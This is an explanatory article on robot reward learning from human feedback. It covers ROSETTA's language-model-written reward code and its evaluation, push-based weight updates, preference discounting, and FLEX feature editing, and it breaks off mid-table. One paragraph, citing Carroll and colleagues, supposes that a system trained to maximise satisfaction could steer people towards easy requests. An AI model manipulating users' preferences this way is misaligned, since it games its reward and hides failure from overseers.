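| Code execution | Code that crashes in the simulator |
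| Geometry | Confusing an object's centre with its surface, ignoring the thickness of a bin's walls, mixing up axes, or penalising movement so heavily that the robot stalls |
| Target position | Leaving out a coordinate, often the height, or giving a direction such as "down" with no end point |
| Reward design | Giving no credit for getting closer, letting a penalty grow when it should be flat, or allowing the robot to stop near the target without reaching it |
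| Masking | Rewarding a stage only after its completion, or paying the robot less as it moves on to the next stage |

For example, the simulator gives a ball's position as its centre. The ball in the pushing task has a radius of 6 cm, so `push_point` has to be more than 6 cm behind the centre. If o1-mini left out the radius, the reward would draw the gripper towards a point inside the ball. Axes are just as easy to confuse, since x runs from front to back in the geometry check but from left to right in the scene description that gpt-4o receives for the same task.

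The execution check runs after the first draft and again after the last revision. If the code crashes, o1-mini receives the error message and the faulty line, and must fix the problem without running its own tests. The skill version has a shorter list, which covers geometry, the range of reward values and formatting.

Only the execution check runs the code. In the others, o1-mini rereads its own work, so it may overlook the same mistake twice. The questions cover general errors in reward design, not whether the code does what the person requested. If gpt-4o misread the remark during grounding, the error can pass every check and reach training.

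### Training several candidates and choosing one

Each revision produces another version of the reward function. A later revision isn't always better, because advice that helps with one request may be irrelevant to another. The researchers therefore keep several versions. To estimate cost, they assume seven versions per change of preference, three of which are used in training.

For continuous control, the agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects new attempts with the current policy and then changes the policy by a limited amount. The agent practises in 1,024 copies of the scene at once. A policy trains for 20 million steps on the ball-pushing task, or 400,000 full-length episodes of 50 steps. A policy for placing a sphere in a bin trains for 100 million steps, so training three versions takes 300 million.

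The skill version uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn repeatedly from stored attempts and encourages the policy to vary its actions. Training stops once the policy succeeds in at least 90% of test runs, or after 200 million low-level steps. Early in training, most attempts fail before reaching the later stages of a task, so the system draws its practice data evenly from all stages. Otherwise, the arm would get very little practice at later steps, such as placing the last cube.

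The training appendix gives these budgets in steps, without hours or hardware. The annotators' schedule roughly indicates the wait: a sequence of four preferences took two to four days, or half a day to a day per round. That includes delays by the annotators, who had up to 24 hours to reply, and it is unclear how much of the rest was training. Filling in a form took one to three minutes. Some other systems avoid this wait by giving the new reward to a planner instead of retraining a policy.

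After training, the system selects one policy from each run, usually the one with the highest success rate. If the success rate was zero throughout, it selects the policy with the highest average reward, so the annotator may still see a policy that never met its own success condition. The annotator watches a two- to six-second video of each candidate and picks a favourite.

A person has to make this choice because each version of the code can define success differently, so the candidates' success rates aren't comparable. One version might count the ball as centred within 2 cm and another within 5 cm, and the looser definition would probably produce the higher success rate even if the behaviour was worse. A single short video can also show a lucky attempt by an unreliable policy. After the next remark, the models revise the reward function of the policy the annotator chose.

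### What the annotators could not ask for

Annotators could phrase a request however they liked, but Srivastava and colleagues restricted what they could request. The main limits were:

- **No reference to past states.** An annotator could not ask the gripper to pause 2 cm above a sphere and then continue down. Under continuous control, the reward function receives only the current state, and a gripper that has just arrived at 2 cm looks the same as one that has already paused there. The most successful agents stopped above the sphere and never moved on.
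- **No several goals at once.** This ruled out requests with multiple complex goals that the robot had to achieve simultaneously. Such requests were rare anyway, because annotators soon realised that they were unrealistic.
- **No long tasks under continuous control.** Suppose the robot has to put down one object and then fetch another. Once it lets go of the first, its gripper is open and empty, as it was at the start, so a reward for gripping the first object may draw it back. The skill version avoids this problem with a counter that records the current stage.

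The robot and the simulator imposed other limits. In the skill version, annotators could comment only on positions and couldn't ask the arm to pull anything. Under continuous control, the researchers discouraged requests to release an object and asked annotators to tolerate some jitter unless they wanted smoother movement. The feedback form also ruled out comments on speed, but the published examples include requests to slow down.

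The researchers accepted some requests that broke the rules, partly to show where the system fails. Annotators often asked for long tasks under continuous control without realising it. For example, one made the seemingly minor request that the robot release a sphere after placing it, but the arm was still holding the sphere two rounds later.

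## How well single-instruction reward writing worked in tests

Within those limits, Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 preferences and reported a success rate of 87% and a satisfaction rate of 86%. The two rates measure different things, and for about a third of the preferences they come from different policies.

### What the researchers counted

Five annotators supplied the preferences in 35 chains, with one annotator per chain. In each chain, the annotator watched a first video, stated a preference, rated the result and then stated another preference. A later preference could therefore build on an earlier one or contradict it, as in real use.

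Twenty chains of four preferences each tested continuous control. Ten involved pushing a ball to a target, and ten involved placing a sphere in a bin. The other 15 chains had two or three preferences each and tested the skill version in scenes with three cubes, a drawer or two bins.

The satisfaction rate comes from asking annotators whether they were more satisfied with their favourite new video than with the previous one. This is a fairly low bar, because the previous video shows the arm before it received the request, so a policy that gets halfway to the new goal can pass. The form also asked whether the arm had followed all, some or none of the request, and whether it had got worse in any respect, but the headline figures leave those answers out.

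Annotators also rated how much more satisfied or dissatisfied they were, from 1 to 5. Srivastava and colleagues converted the rating into a satisfaction score, which amounts to:

score = 50 + 12.5 × (rating − 1) if the annotator was more satisfied

score = 50 − 12.5 × (rating − 1) if they were not

A score of 50 means no change, and 100 is the best possible rating.

The 87% success rate is an average over preferences. For each preference, the researchers used the trained policy with the highest success rate, whether or not the annotator chose it. The generated code defines success, so the figure measures how well the agent learned the goal that o1-mini wrote.

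For the third measure, volunteer roboticists read the text and code and scored how faithfully the grounded remark reflected the original, how well the plan fitted the grounded remark, and how well the code fitted the plan. They did not judge whether the reward would train well. The product of the three scores averaged 78% across preferences.

| | Continuous control | Skill version |
|---|---|---|
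| Preferences | 80 | 36 |
| Success rate | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Satisfaction rate | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Satisfaction score | 76.4 | 92.4 |
| Expert score: grounding | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Expert score: staging | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Expert score: coding | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Expert score: combined | 78.1% | 78.6% |

The combined expert scores leave out preferences that the experts found hard to interpret, although a household robot would still have to respond to such requests. Multiplying the three averages in the table gives lower figures, 71% for continuous control and 60% for the skill version. The exclusions probably account for part of the gap, but the two calculations would differ somewhat even on identical data.

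Annotators much preferred the skill version's results, even though its policies succeeded less often. This may be because its ready-made skills move the arm smoothly, whereas the continuous-control policies tended to jitter.

If the 116 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 86% would be about plus or minus six percentage points. But the answers came from five people, so the real margin is probably wider.

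### Results over four rounds

Srivastava and colleagues also break the results down by round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94.6% | 89.4% | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| Satisfaction rate | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 89.5% |
| Satisfaction score | 90.0 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 78.9 |
| Preferences with a policy above 50% success | 95.2% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |

This table appears to cover only continuous control, although they describe it as covering all environments. Its four success rates average 89.1%, close to the 89.2% for continuous control and well above the overall 87%. Its satisfaction rates match 18 out of 20, 16 out of 20, 16 out of 20 and 17 out of 19 yes answers. These total 67 out of 79, or 84.8%, the same as the continuous-control figure. The table therefore seems to contain no evidence about how well the skill version keeps working over a chain.

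The satisfaction scores don't match as closely. The four rounds average about 80, but the continuous-control score is 76.4. The first round's 90.0 may be a copying error, since it repeats that round's satisfaction rate, and a score of about 74 would produce the right average. In that case, satisfaction scores would have stayed roughly level across the four rounds instead of dropping after the first.

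Each round had only about 20 chains, so the drop in satisfaction rate from 90% to 80% amounts to two answers. Success fell more in round four. In round three, every preference had at least one policy that succeeded more than half the time, but in round four a quarter of the preferences had none. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the decline to annotators who kept pressing a difficult request and to errors that carried over from earlier rounds. But annotators were about as likely to be more satisfied in round four as in round one.

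A person who uses the robot for four rounds may care more about the whole chain than about any one round. The rounds aren't independent, because a bad reward function becomes the starting point for the next one and the same person judges every round. If they were independent, the chance of a yes at all four would be 0.900 × 0.800 × 0.800 × 0.895, or about 52%. From the rates alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 40%, if no chain had more than one bad round, to 80%, if the bad rounds fell in the same chains.

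### The comparison with Eureka and Text2Reward

Srivastava and colleagues gave Eureka and Text2Reward the same kind of raw remark that ROSETTA receives. Each method started from the simulator's original reward function and had one round to respond. The annotator then chose among videos of the resulting policies.

ROSETTA did better than Eureka and Text2Reward on preferences that changed the task, whether they altered the definition of success or another aspect of behaviour, and on remarks that only make sense in context. Srivastava and colleagues report a 33% overall advantage in satisfaction but don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. On their project page, they report that Eureka and Text2Reward did as well or better on corrective preferences. The overall advantage therefore depends on the mix of requests. Four in five of the collected preferences changed the task,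 but someone who mostly asks for corrections, such as neater stacking, might see no benefit from ROSETTA.

The one-round limit suits ROSETTA, which does more work in each round. The researchers estimate that one ROSETTA round trains three policies, as many as Text2Reward trains in its usual three rounds. A full set of Eureka searches trains 400. The limit still makes sense if the aim is to save the person's effort. In this test, the annotator's judgement replaced Eureka's fixed measure of success, so every extra iteration would have required another human evaluation.

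However, the test does not show whether more feedback would let the other methods match ROSETTA. Text2Reward might do so after a second remark about the same wish, or never. If one more remark were enough, some people would accept that in exchange for a simpler system.

The success rates are harder to compare fairly. ROSETTA can rewrite the code that defines success, but Srivastava and colleagues note that the other two methods are "explicitly unable to change task requirements". A baseline prompt in the paper's appendix is for generating a new reward function only, and its worked example corrects a robot that fails to grasp an object. Under the old success condition, even a perfect grey-purple-green tower would count as a failure, so the test's design partly accounts for a low success rate on task-changing preferences.

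The old condition may also have affected the satisfaction ratings. The researchers say they applied ROSETTA's training procedure to the other methods. If that included keeping the version of each policy with the highest success rate, it would tend to pick the version best at the abandoned task, and annotators would never see a version that came closer to the new task.

Finally, the comparison used 30 additional preferences that the researchers had classed as difficult. Hard requests help distinguish between methods, but they favour a system designed for difficult language and make the results less typical of ordinary use. ROSETTA's scores in this comparison may therefore differ from its scores on the main set. For context-dependent remarks, for example, Srivastava and colleagues report a satisfaction score of 76% in one place and 80% in another, perhaps because the two figures cover different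 sets of preferences.

### What each module contributed

The researchers also tested ROSETTA with one part missing at a time:

- **Without grounding**, the staging step received the person's original words. On context-dependent remarks, the satisfaction score fell from 80% to 68% and the satisfaction rate from 84.6% to 70%.
- **Without staging**, the coding model worked directly from the grounded remark. The overall satisfaction score was 22.2% worse.
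- **Without the follow-up checks**, ROSETTA did as well as the full system only on corrective preferences. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra advice distracted the coding model when the task had not changed.

These results support the claim that interpreting the remark and planning the stages are worth the extra queries. However, the samples may be very small, since 84.6% would fit 11 yes answers out of 13, and 70% would fit 7 out of 10.

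Even without the grounding step, the system left annotators more satisfied 70% of the time on remarks that depend heavily on context. The full system's 86% satisfaction rate should be compared with a baseline of that kind rather than with zero.

Its success rate was also high, sometimes higher than the full system's. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the later modules often ignored an unclear remark and returned something close to the old reward function. The agent succeeded because it could already learn the old task. This did no harm with corrective preferences, since the old goal was still the right one.

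### Why success and satisfaction came apart

The full system sometimes made the same mistake when a person phrased a request unusually. It generated a lightly edited copy of the previous reward code, and the policy then achieved a high success rate on a task the person was no longer asking for.

In the reverse case, an annotator asked for the arm to push a ball along the table to a spot next to the bin instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there. The annotator preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently towards the bin, even though its success rate was zero.

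Srivastava and colleagues attribute this result to several causes. The person's remark did not make clear that they cared more about the pushing than about where the ball ended up. The code also set an exact target point, because agents usually learn to reach a point more easily than a region, but this point was hard to reach by pushing. A penalty for opening the gripper was meant to discourage grasping, but the success bonus outweighed it.

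Only 66% of the policies annotators picked had the highest success rate among the options. With three options and no ties, random choice would give about 33%, so success rate helps predict what people like. But if ROSETTA had chosen automatically by success rate, it would have picked a different policy from the annotator about a third of the time.

About 90% of preferences had at least one policy that succeeded more than half the time, but only 73% of the chosen policies succeeded at least half the time. So in roughly one case in six, the annotator seems to have passed over a policy that usually met its own success condition in favour of one that usually did not.

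Part of the gap between success rates and satisfaction scores comes from judging a policy by one short video. In a cube task, an annotator asked for the green cube to go next to the purple one and for the red cube to go on top of both. The annotator saw the arm do exactly this in the video and gave the policy a score of 100, but it succeeded in 60% of test runs. Across all requests for a specific position, the success rate was also 60%, and the satisfaction score was 92%.

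The expert reading helps locate the fault when satisfaction and success don't match, but it takes skilled people's time. Srivastava and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest an automatic measure might be cheaper and more objective.

### A chain that recovered and a chain that failed

The chain that ended with a spinning ball received these scores:

| Round | Request | Result | Satisfaction score |
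|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push the ball as far right as possible | The arm pushed it all the way to the right | 87.5 |
| 2 | Push the ball with the best spinning motion possible | The arm spun the ball sideways and pushed it to the right | 75 |
| 3 | Perhaps just rotate the ball with the gripper | The arm pushed the ball to the right of the target while rotating it | 50 |
| 4 | Stop pushing it to the goal and spin it in place | The arm slowly rotated the ball by twisting the gripper | 100 |

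The average score is 78, close to the average for the whole study. The fourth request largely repeats the third, because the goal sentence had kept the target position that the annotator no longer wanted. The annotator had to ask twice for a ball that simply rotates. The satisfaction rate counts the two requests as separate preferences, so the chain looks at first like three good updates and one neutral one.

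The annotator also made the last request easier to carry out by explicitly ruling out the old goal and suggesting twisting the gripper on top of the ball, although the feedback form had asked people not to propose technical mechanisms. GPT-4o copied that suggestion into the new goal sentence. Some of the improvement from 50 to 100 therefore came from the annotator, who had learned from two videos what to specify.

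In another chain, the mistake was in the code, which the annotator had no way to see. The arm had to pick up an apple and put it in a drawer along with another object. The generated reward set the gripper's target 0.1 m above the apple's position, with a comment explaining that the arm should approach from above. But the pick skill closes the gripper at the target point, so it would miss the apple.

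The first policy trained on this code still worked, and the annotator saw both objects go into the drawer and the drawer close. The success condition was correct, and Srivastava and colleagues say the agent also had some luck. It probably tried a lower position by chance, and the reward for completing the stage then outweighed the reward for aiming too high.

In the next round, o1-mini received the old reward function as part of the environment code and rewrote the target calculation slightly differently, with the same 0.1 m offset. The agent had been lucky in the earlier round, but this time the arm repeatedly reached for the apple without going low enough, and the success rate and satisfaction score were both zero. None of the checks caught the error in either round. The code ran without crashing, and the annotator had in effect approved it by being satisfied with the earlier result.

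This failure is a side effect of including the old reward code in the prompt, which is useful because it preserves earlier preferences but also carries over earlier mistakes.

Later rounds can sometimes correct errors from earlier ones. In the chain about releasing a sphere, the annotator eventually told the arm to put the sphere straight down into the corner of the bin, and the arm did. Srivastava and colleagues count this as a recovery, but they don't mention the arm releasing the sphere, which was what the annotator first wanted.

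The annotators adapted too, by learning not to ask for several goals at once. A system's satisfaction rate can therefore rise without the system improving, because people stop asking for what it can't do. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI system for influencing what people want. ROSETTA has no such incentive within a round, because its policies earn reward for moving cubes and balls, not for the person's later answers. It could arise if a designer trained the whole system to maximise satisfaction over a chain. The system could then score as well by steering people towards easy requests as by learning to satisfy hard ones, and the designer couldn't tell which had happened from the ratings alone.

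### Moving to a real robot

Srivastava and colleagues tested the cube tasks on a physical arm, using four chains of two preferences each. They trained the policies in simulation and did not retrain them on the real arm. A program called FoundationPose estimated each cube's position from a colour camera image, and the policy used those positions to choose skills and locations.

The average success rate was 72.5% for the first preference in each chain and 80.0% for the second. The two rounds used different requests, so the higher second figure doesn't show that the system improved with practice. In one branch, the person first asked for grey-purple-green and then for the cubes to stand in a line. Other requests were for green in the middle or for a complete new order from bottom to top.

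Srivastava and colleagues report no gap between simulation and reality, though on their project page they add the condition that the robot has the correct positions. This condition matters because finding objects through a camera is one of the main difficulties that simulation removes. The skill version is also easier to transfer, since its policy doesn't control the detailed movements. The test shows that rewritten rewards can produce working behaviour on a physical robot, but it covered only eight preferences in one kind of scene, so it gives little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. The reported results don't include ratings of how satisfied people were.

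### Evidence from outside the study

No independent group appears to have published a replication of ROSETTA or a rerun with newer language models. The nearest outside evidence comes from *Residual Reward Models*, which tested a reward function that a language model wrote and never revised. For a walking robot, the researchers sampled five candidates and kept the one that performed best. That function measured the right quantities, namely forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but it penalised the robot for walking faster than 1 m/s or standing taller than 1.2 m, though neither is a fault in that task.

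That model had none of ROSETTA's grounding, staging or checks, so its errors can't be used to estimate ROSETTA's. As with the 0.1 m offset, though, the approach was right but a number was wrong. Such mistakes are hard to spot by reading the code, because every line has a sensible purpose.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring a robot's progress, identifies a different weakness in generated reward code, which is that it can only use the quantities the environment makes available. If these miss something important about the task, a precise reward can still fail to describe the behaviour the person wants. ROSETTA's simulator supplies exact positions and speeds, which suit requests about order and location. It has no direct measure of whether a movement looks gentle or careful, so the coding model has to substitute something measurable, such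 as a speed limit.

Newer language models might misread fewer remarks and copy fewer bad offsets than gpt-4o and o1-mini. But they could not compensate for information that the environment never records, and they wouldn't remove the need to train a policy after each remark.

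## Adjusting reward weights and features from one correction

If the reward function already measures speed and distance from a laptop, the system can handle a request to slow down or keep away from the laptop by changing how much each feature counts, without new reward code. In the weighted-sum form, R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), this means changing a few numbers in θ and leaving the features Φ the same. The robot can then plan a new movement with the new weights, sometimes before it has finished the old one.

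### Learning from a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug to a table, and a person pushes the arm down because they think it is holding the mug too high. Robots that work near people usually give way to a push and then return to the planned path, a behaviour that engineers call impedance control. The person would therefore have to keep pushing until the mug reached the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong reward weights.

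A push acts at one moment, but the reward function scores a whole trajectory, so the method first estimates the trajectory the person wants, τ_H. It bends the robot's planned trajectory, τ_R, in the direction of the push and spreads the bend smoothly over the neighbouring points.

Next, the method needs a model of why people push. It assumes that τ_H scores well under the person's true weights θ but doesn't stray far from τ_R, since a bigger change takes more effort:

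P(τ_H | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(τ_H) − λ‖τ_H − τ_R‖²)

Here, λ sets how much the person minds the effort. An exact probability would require summing this expression over every possible trajectory, which takes too long. Bajcsy and colleagues use an approximation in which the weights appear only in the term θ · [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)], the score of the person's trajectory minus the score of the robot's.

They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights, θ(0). After several pushes, the most probable weights are those that maximise

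Σ θ · [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)] − ‖θ − θ(0)‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over the pushes. The first part favours weights that explain the pushes, and the second penalises weights far from the starting ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ(0) + α Σ [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)]. Each push adds one term to the sum, so the robot can update its weights without going back over earlier pushes:

new weights = old weights + α × [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)]

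The constant α is the step size. Suppose one feature measures how close the mug stays to the table, from 0 to 1. If it is 0.4 on the planned trajectory and 0.7 on the one the person wants, and α is 0.5, the feature's weight rises by 0.15. The robot then replans the whole movement, so it also lowers the mug on parts of the path that the person didn't correct. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns to move closer to one table and then also moves closer to a second.

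The update runs at every time step while the person is pushing, so a one-second push can change the weights many times. The person still intervenes only once, and the robot changes course during the same task.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues compared the learning robot with one that used impedance control alone. With the learning robot, people pushed for less time and with less total force, and the arm came closer to the desired movement (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, people rated how well the robot understood them at 5.10 for the learning robot and 1.70 for the other. But they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One person said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes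 seem to "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

This early test was fairly easy. The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, and the method it was compared with could not learn. The researchers chose the desired movement and showed it to the participants beforehand, so nobody changed their mind during the task.

Pushes are also imprecise. A person who pushes a cup lower may tilt it by accident, and the update then changes the weight for tilt as well as height. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of time steps that needed a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

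Their study with 12 people gave more mixed results. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both height and tilt, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, this rule protected the tilt weight, but the robot learned the height weight less accurately. Participants felt less need to undo mistakes with the one-feature rule, but they didn't push for significantly less time or with significantly less force.

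Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from a sequence of pushes together. All this work treats the pushes as evidence about one set of true weights that stays the same during the task.

If the person changes their mind, the old pushes still count in full toward the sum. But people stop pushing once the robot does what they want, so the sum stops growing. To reverse a preference, they only have to undo the pushes that produced the old behaviour. In a system based on comparisons, they would also have to outweigh every answer they gave after the robot had learned the old preference.

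### Learning from comparative remarks

People can also give a direction in words, such as "move farther from the stove". In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, one neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each remark. The researchers trained the two together so that adding a remark's numbers to a trajectory's gives the numbers of an imagined, improved trajectory. The robot then learns a reward function, another neural network, that scores the improved trajectory above the original. It also learns to score the requested improvement above others the person could have requested. Ten people taught a real arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, using both this method and one in which they chose between pairs of trajectories. The language method scored 23.9% higher in a survey, and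 each query took 11.3% less time, including typing. But the training data had to include 321 trajectories of the task, and each person answered 20 queries per method. Average ratings of the language method's results also fell between the fifth and tenth queries, perhaps by chance in such a small group.

### How far to move after each signal

The same researchers tested a version without memory, which moves to whichever stored trajectory best fits the latest remark. In simulation it improved the robot's behaviour but didn't reach the best trajectory, and it could get stuck in a loop between good trajectories because it ignored every earlier remark. A robot that averages all the remarks it has heard would avoid the loop, but would respond slowly when the person changed their mind.

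Most systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a robot keeps an estimate m of some preference, such as the right speed, and moves it a fraction a of the way towards each new signal s:

new m = m + a × (s − m)

If the preference jumps to a new value and stays there, each signal multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a. Apart from noise, a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of the initial error remains after n signals.

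Noise makes large steps risky. Let σ² be the variance of the signals and V the long-run variance of the estimate. Each update with step size a multiplies the old variance by (1 − a)² and adds a²σ² from the new signal. In the long run the variance stops changing, so V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², which gives V = σ² × a / (2 − a).

| Step a | Error left after 1 signal | Error left after 10 signals | Long-run variance (signal's = 1) |
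|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 11% | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% | 0.03 |

For example, a person wants a robot arm to move at 30 cm/s, then fills the cup with coffee and wants 10 cm/s. Their signals are typically off by 5 cm/s in either direction. With a = 1, the robot slows to about 10 cm/s after one signal, but its speed is still typically off by 5 cm/s after later signals because each one replaces the last. With a = 0.2, it slows to only about 26 cm/s after one signal and 12 cm/s after ten, but its random error is typically less than 2 cm/s. The robot with a = 0.2 has the lower average squared error from the seventh signal onwards.

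The push rule behaves similarly when the weights are nearly right. If the feature difference is k times the remaining error in a weight, each update removes a fraction αk of that error, so αk plays the role of a. The robot overshoots if αk is above 1, and each overshoot is larger than the last if αk is above 2.

For a single-step update, a must be close to 1, so the method suits signals that are reliable on their own. A clear sentence is usually more reliable than a shove, which may tilt the cup by accident. When ROSETTA rewrites a reward function, it in effect uses a = 1 for whatever the remark mentions, so a mistake in grounding does a lot of damage.

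### Letting old answers fade

The same tradeoff applies to the earlier comparison example, where all answers counted equally, so reversing 40 answers for fast motion took 41 for slow motion.

Suppose instead that each answer counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. When the person changes their mind, the 40 old answers have a combined weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or about 9.85. Each new answer reduces that weight by a tenth. After six new answers, the old ones still outweigh the new ones, 5.24 to 4.69, but after seven the new ones outweigh the old, 5.22 to 4.71, and the predicted preference reverses. The model predicts "slow" with 90% probability after 22 new answers, compared with 360 under equal weights.

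Discounting limits how precise the estimate can become. Its random error is never smaller than that of an equal-weight average of (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) answers, however many the person gives, where γ is the discount. For γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a step of a = 0.1, that is 19 answers, and a / (2 − a) is 1/19.

| Discount per answer, γ | New answers needed to reverse 40 old ones | Best precision, in equally weighted answers |
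|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 41 | No limit |
| 0.99 | 29 | 199 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 |

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this idea to language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Standard DPO treats a change in preferences as noise in the answers. Their version, non-stationary DPO, needs to know when each answer was given and minimises

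−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(the response the person preferred)

where T is the present and t is the time of the answer. With γ close to 1, this becomes ordinary DPO.

To simulate a change of preferences, Son and colleagues labelled part of a dataset with one reward model and part with another, switching either suddenly or gradually. Non-stationary DPO did significantly better than ordinary DPO on this data, and no worse when preferences were stable. The method trains on a finished dataset and then leaves the model fixed, so the experiments did not test how soon a system responds to a person who has just changed their mind.

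*PREFER* (2026) describes a system that personalises summaries of reviews and adapts during use. When a simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect of the reviews to another, the system followed with a lag. It adapted better when it chose its material partly at random. The robot with the coffee cup similarly needs to show some slow movements before the person can choose one.

*BECON* (2026) reports tests with simulated walking and running robots in which preferences drift at different rates. Faster drift didn't always make adaptation worse. The best results on two measures of online adaptation came at the fastest drift rate for one task and at the slowest for another. A single discount chosen in advance may therefore suit one task but not another.

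Discounting also weakens preferences that haven't changed. Suppose a person gives 40 answers in favour of avoiding a laptop, then 22 answers about speed. If each new answer multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 0.9, the 40 laptop answers then have a combined weight of less than 1, so one new mistaken answer about the laptop would outweigh all of them.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this problem for a system that chooses between responses from different language models. In the paper's example, a user's preferred answer length changes but their preferred formality does not. The system keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error is larger than that average, the system lowers its confidence in the combination of features behind the bad prediction and leaves its confidence in other combinations unchanged. It then tries more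 of the options it is unsure about.

The running average uses the same kind of update as the speed estimate, with a = 0.7, so one surprising answer moves it 70% of the way to the new error level. A large step does little harm here because the average only controls how much the system explores and doesn't directly set its estimate of what the user wants.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on data from 1,500 people who had rated responses from 21 language models, after artificially changing some of the preferences. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as a system that always chose the response it expected to be best. With moderate changes, PEARL scored 4.0 percentage points higher than that system. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model with no updates scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random (0.537).

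The test didn't involve robots, which may spill coffee when they try an uncertain option. PEARL also has to infer from ratings which preference has changed, while a person who can speak to the robot could tell it which one.

### When the reward lacks the right feature

Adjusting the weights doesn't help if the reward function has no feature for what the person cares about. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right features. If it has no feature for the laptop and someone pushes its arm away from the laptop, Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R) doesn't capture that change. The robot either learns nothing or attributes the correction to another feature that happened to change, such as height. It might then carry the coffee higher but still directly over the laptop.

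FLEX, the feature-editing system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses GPT-4o to revise the features through three operations, always in this order:

1. ADD checks whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, GPT-4o proposes one new feature and writes the code to compute it.
2. GENERALIZE looks for the purpose behind the remark and broadens features to match. Distance from the laptop might become distance from all electronic devices.
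3. MASK goes through the features one at a time and removes those that are irrelevant to the task.

After a single remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to electronics and remove an old feature about a bowl. The order matters because a newly added feature may need broadening, and MASK should evaluate each feature in its final form.

GENERALIZE depends on the objects' descriptions. In the coffee task, the designers labelled both the laptop and the phone "electronic", and the prompt allows GPT-4o to generalise using only the listed properties. If the phone lacked that label, FLEX could not use "electronic" to link the two.

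MASK can go wrong if a person still wants something they haven't mentioned lately. To help with this, each prompt includes the earlier corrections.

FLEX uses the person's words to determine which features count, but it still needs demonstrations to learn how much weight to give each one. This relies on the assumption that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards.

### How well feature editing worked

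The researchers first tested FLEX in small grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In one, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three operations. The comparison included three other methods, all using GPT-4o:

- ALGAE can only add features.
- Mask-From-Exhaustive (MFE) starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones.
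- Unscaffolded (USF) asks for the whole new list in one query, without separate operations.

The score is the normalised reward, (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst), so 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
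| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE and MFE were bound to do poorly in scenarios that need edits they can't make. USF can make any edit, so it is a fairer comparison. It nearly matched FLEX when the task needed both adding and masking, but scored only 0.64 when the task only needed one added feature. Splitting the work into separate questions seems to make GPT-4o more consistent.

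The scenarios also leave some doubt about how FLEX decides when to generalise. In the kitchen world, the researchers list the same remark and the same starting features for the "mask" and "mask and generalize" scenarios, but the right answer is to keep the stove feature as it is in the first and broaden it to all heat sources in the second. FLEX must therefore use something else, such as the objects in the scene, to choose between them.

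In separate trials of each operation, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would produce at least one wrong edit. FLEX's rewards were still close to 1 in most scenarios, so many wrong edits may have little effect on behaviour. For example, the robot could learn from the demonstrations to give an irrelevant feature a weight near zero.

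A second test used a simulated arm and sequences of five corrections, with different objects on the table at each stage. The coffee sequence went as follows:

| Stage | What is on the table | Example remark | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add closeness to the bowl |
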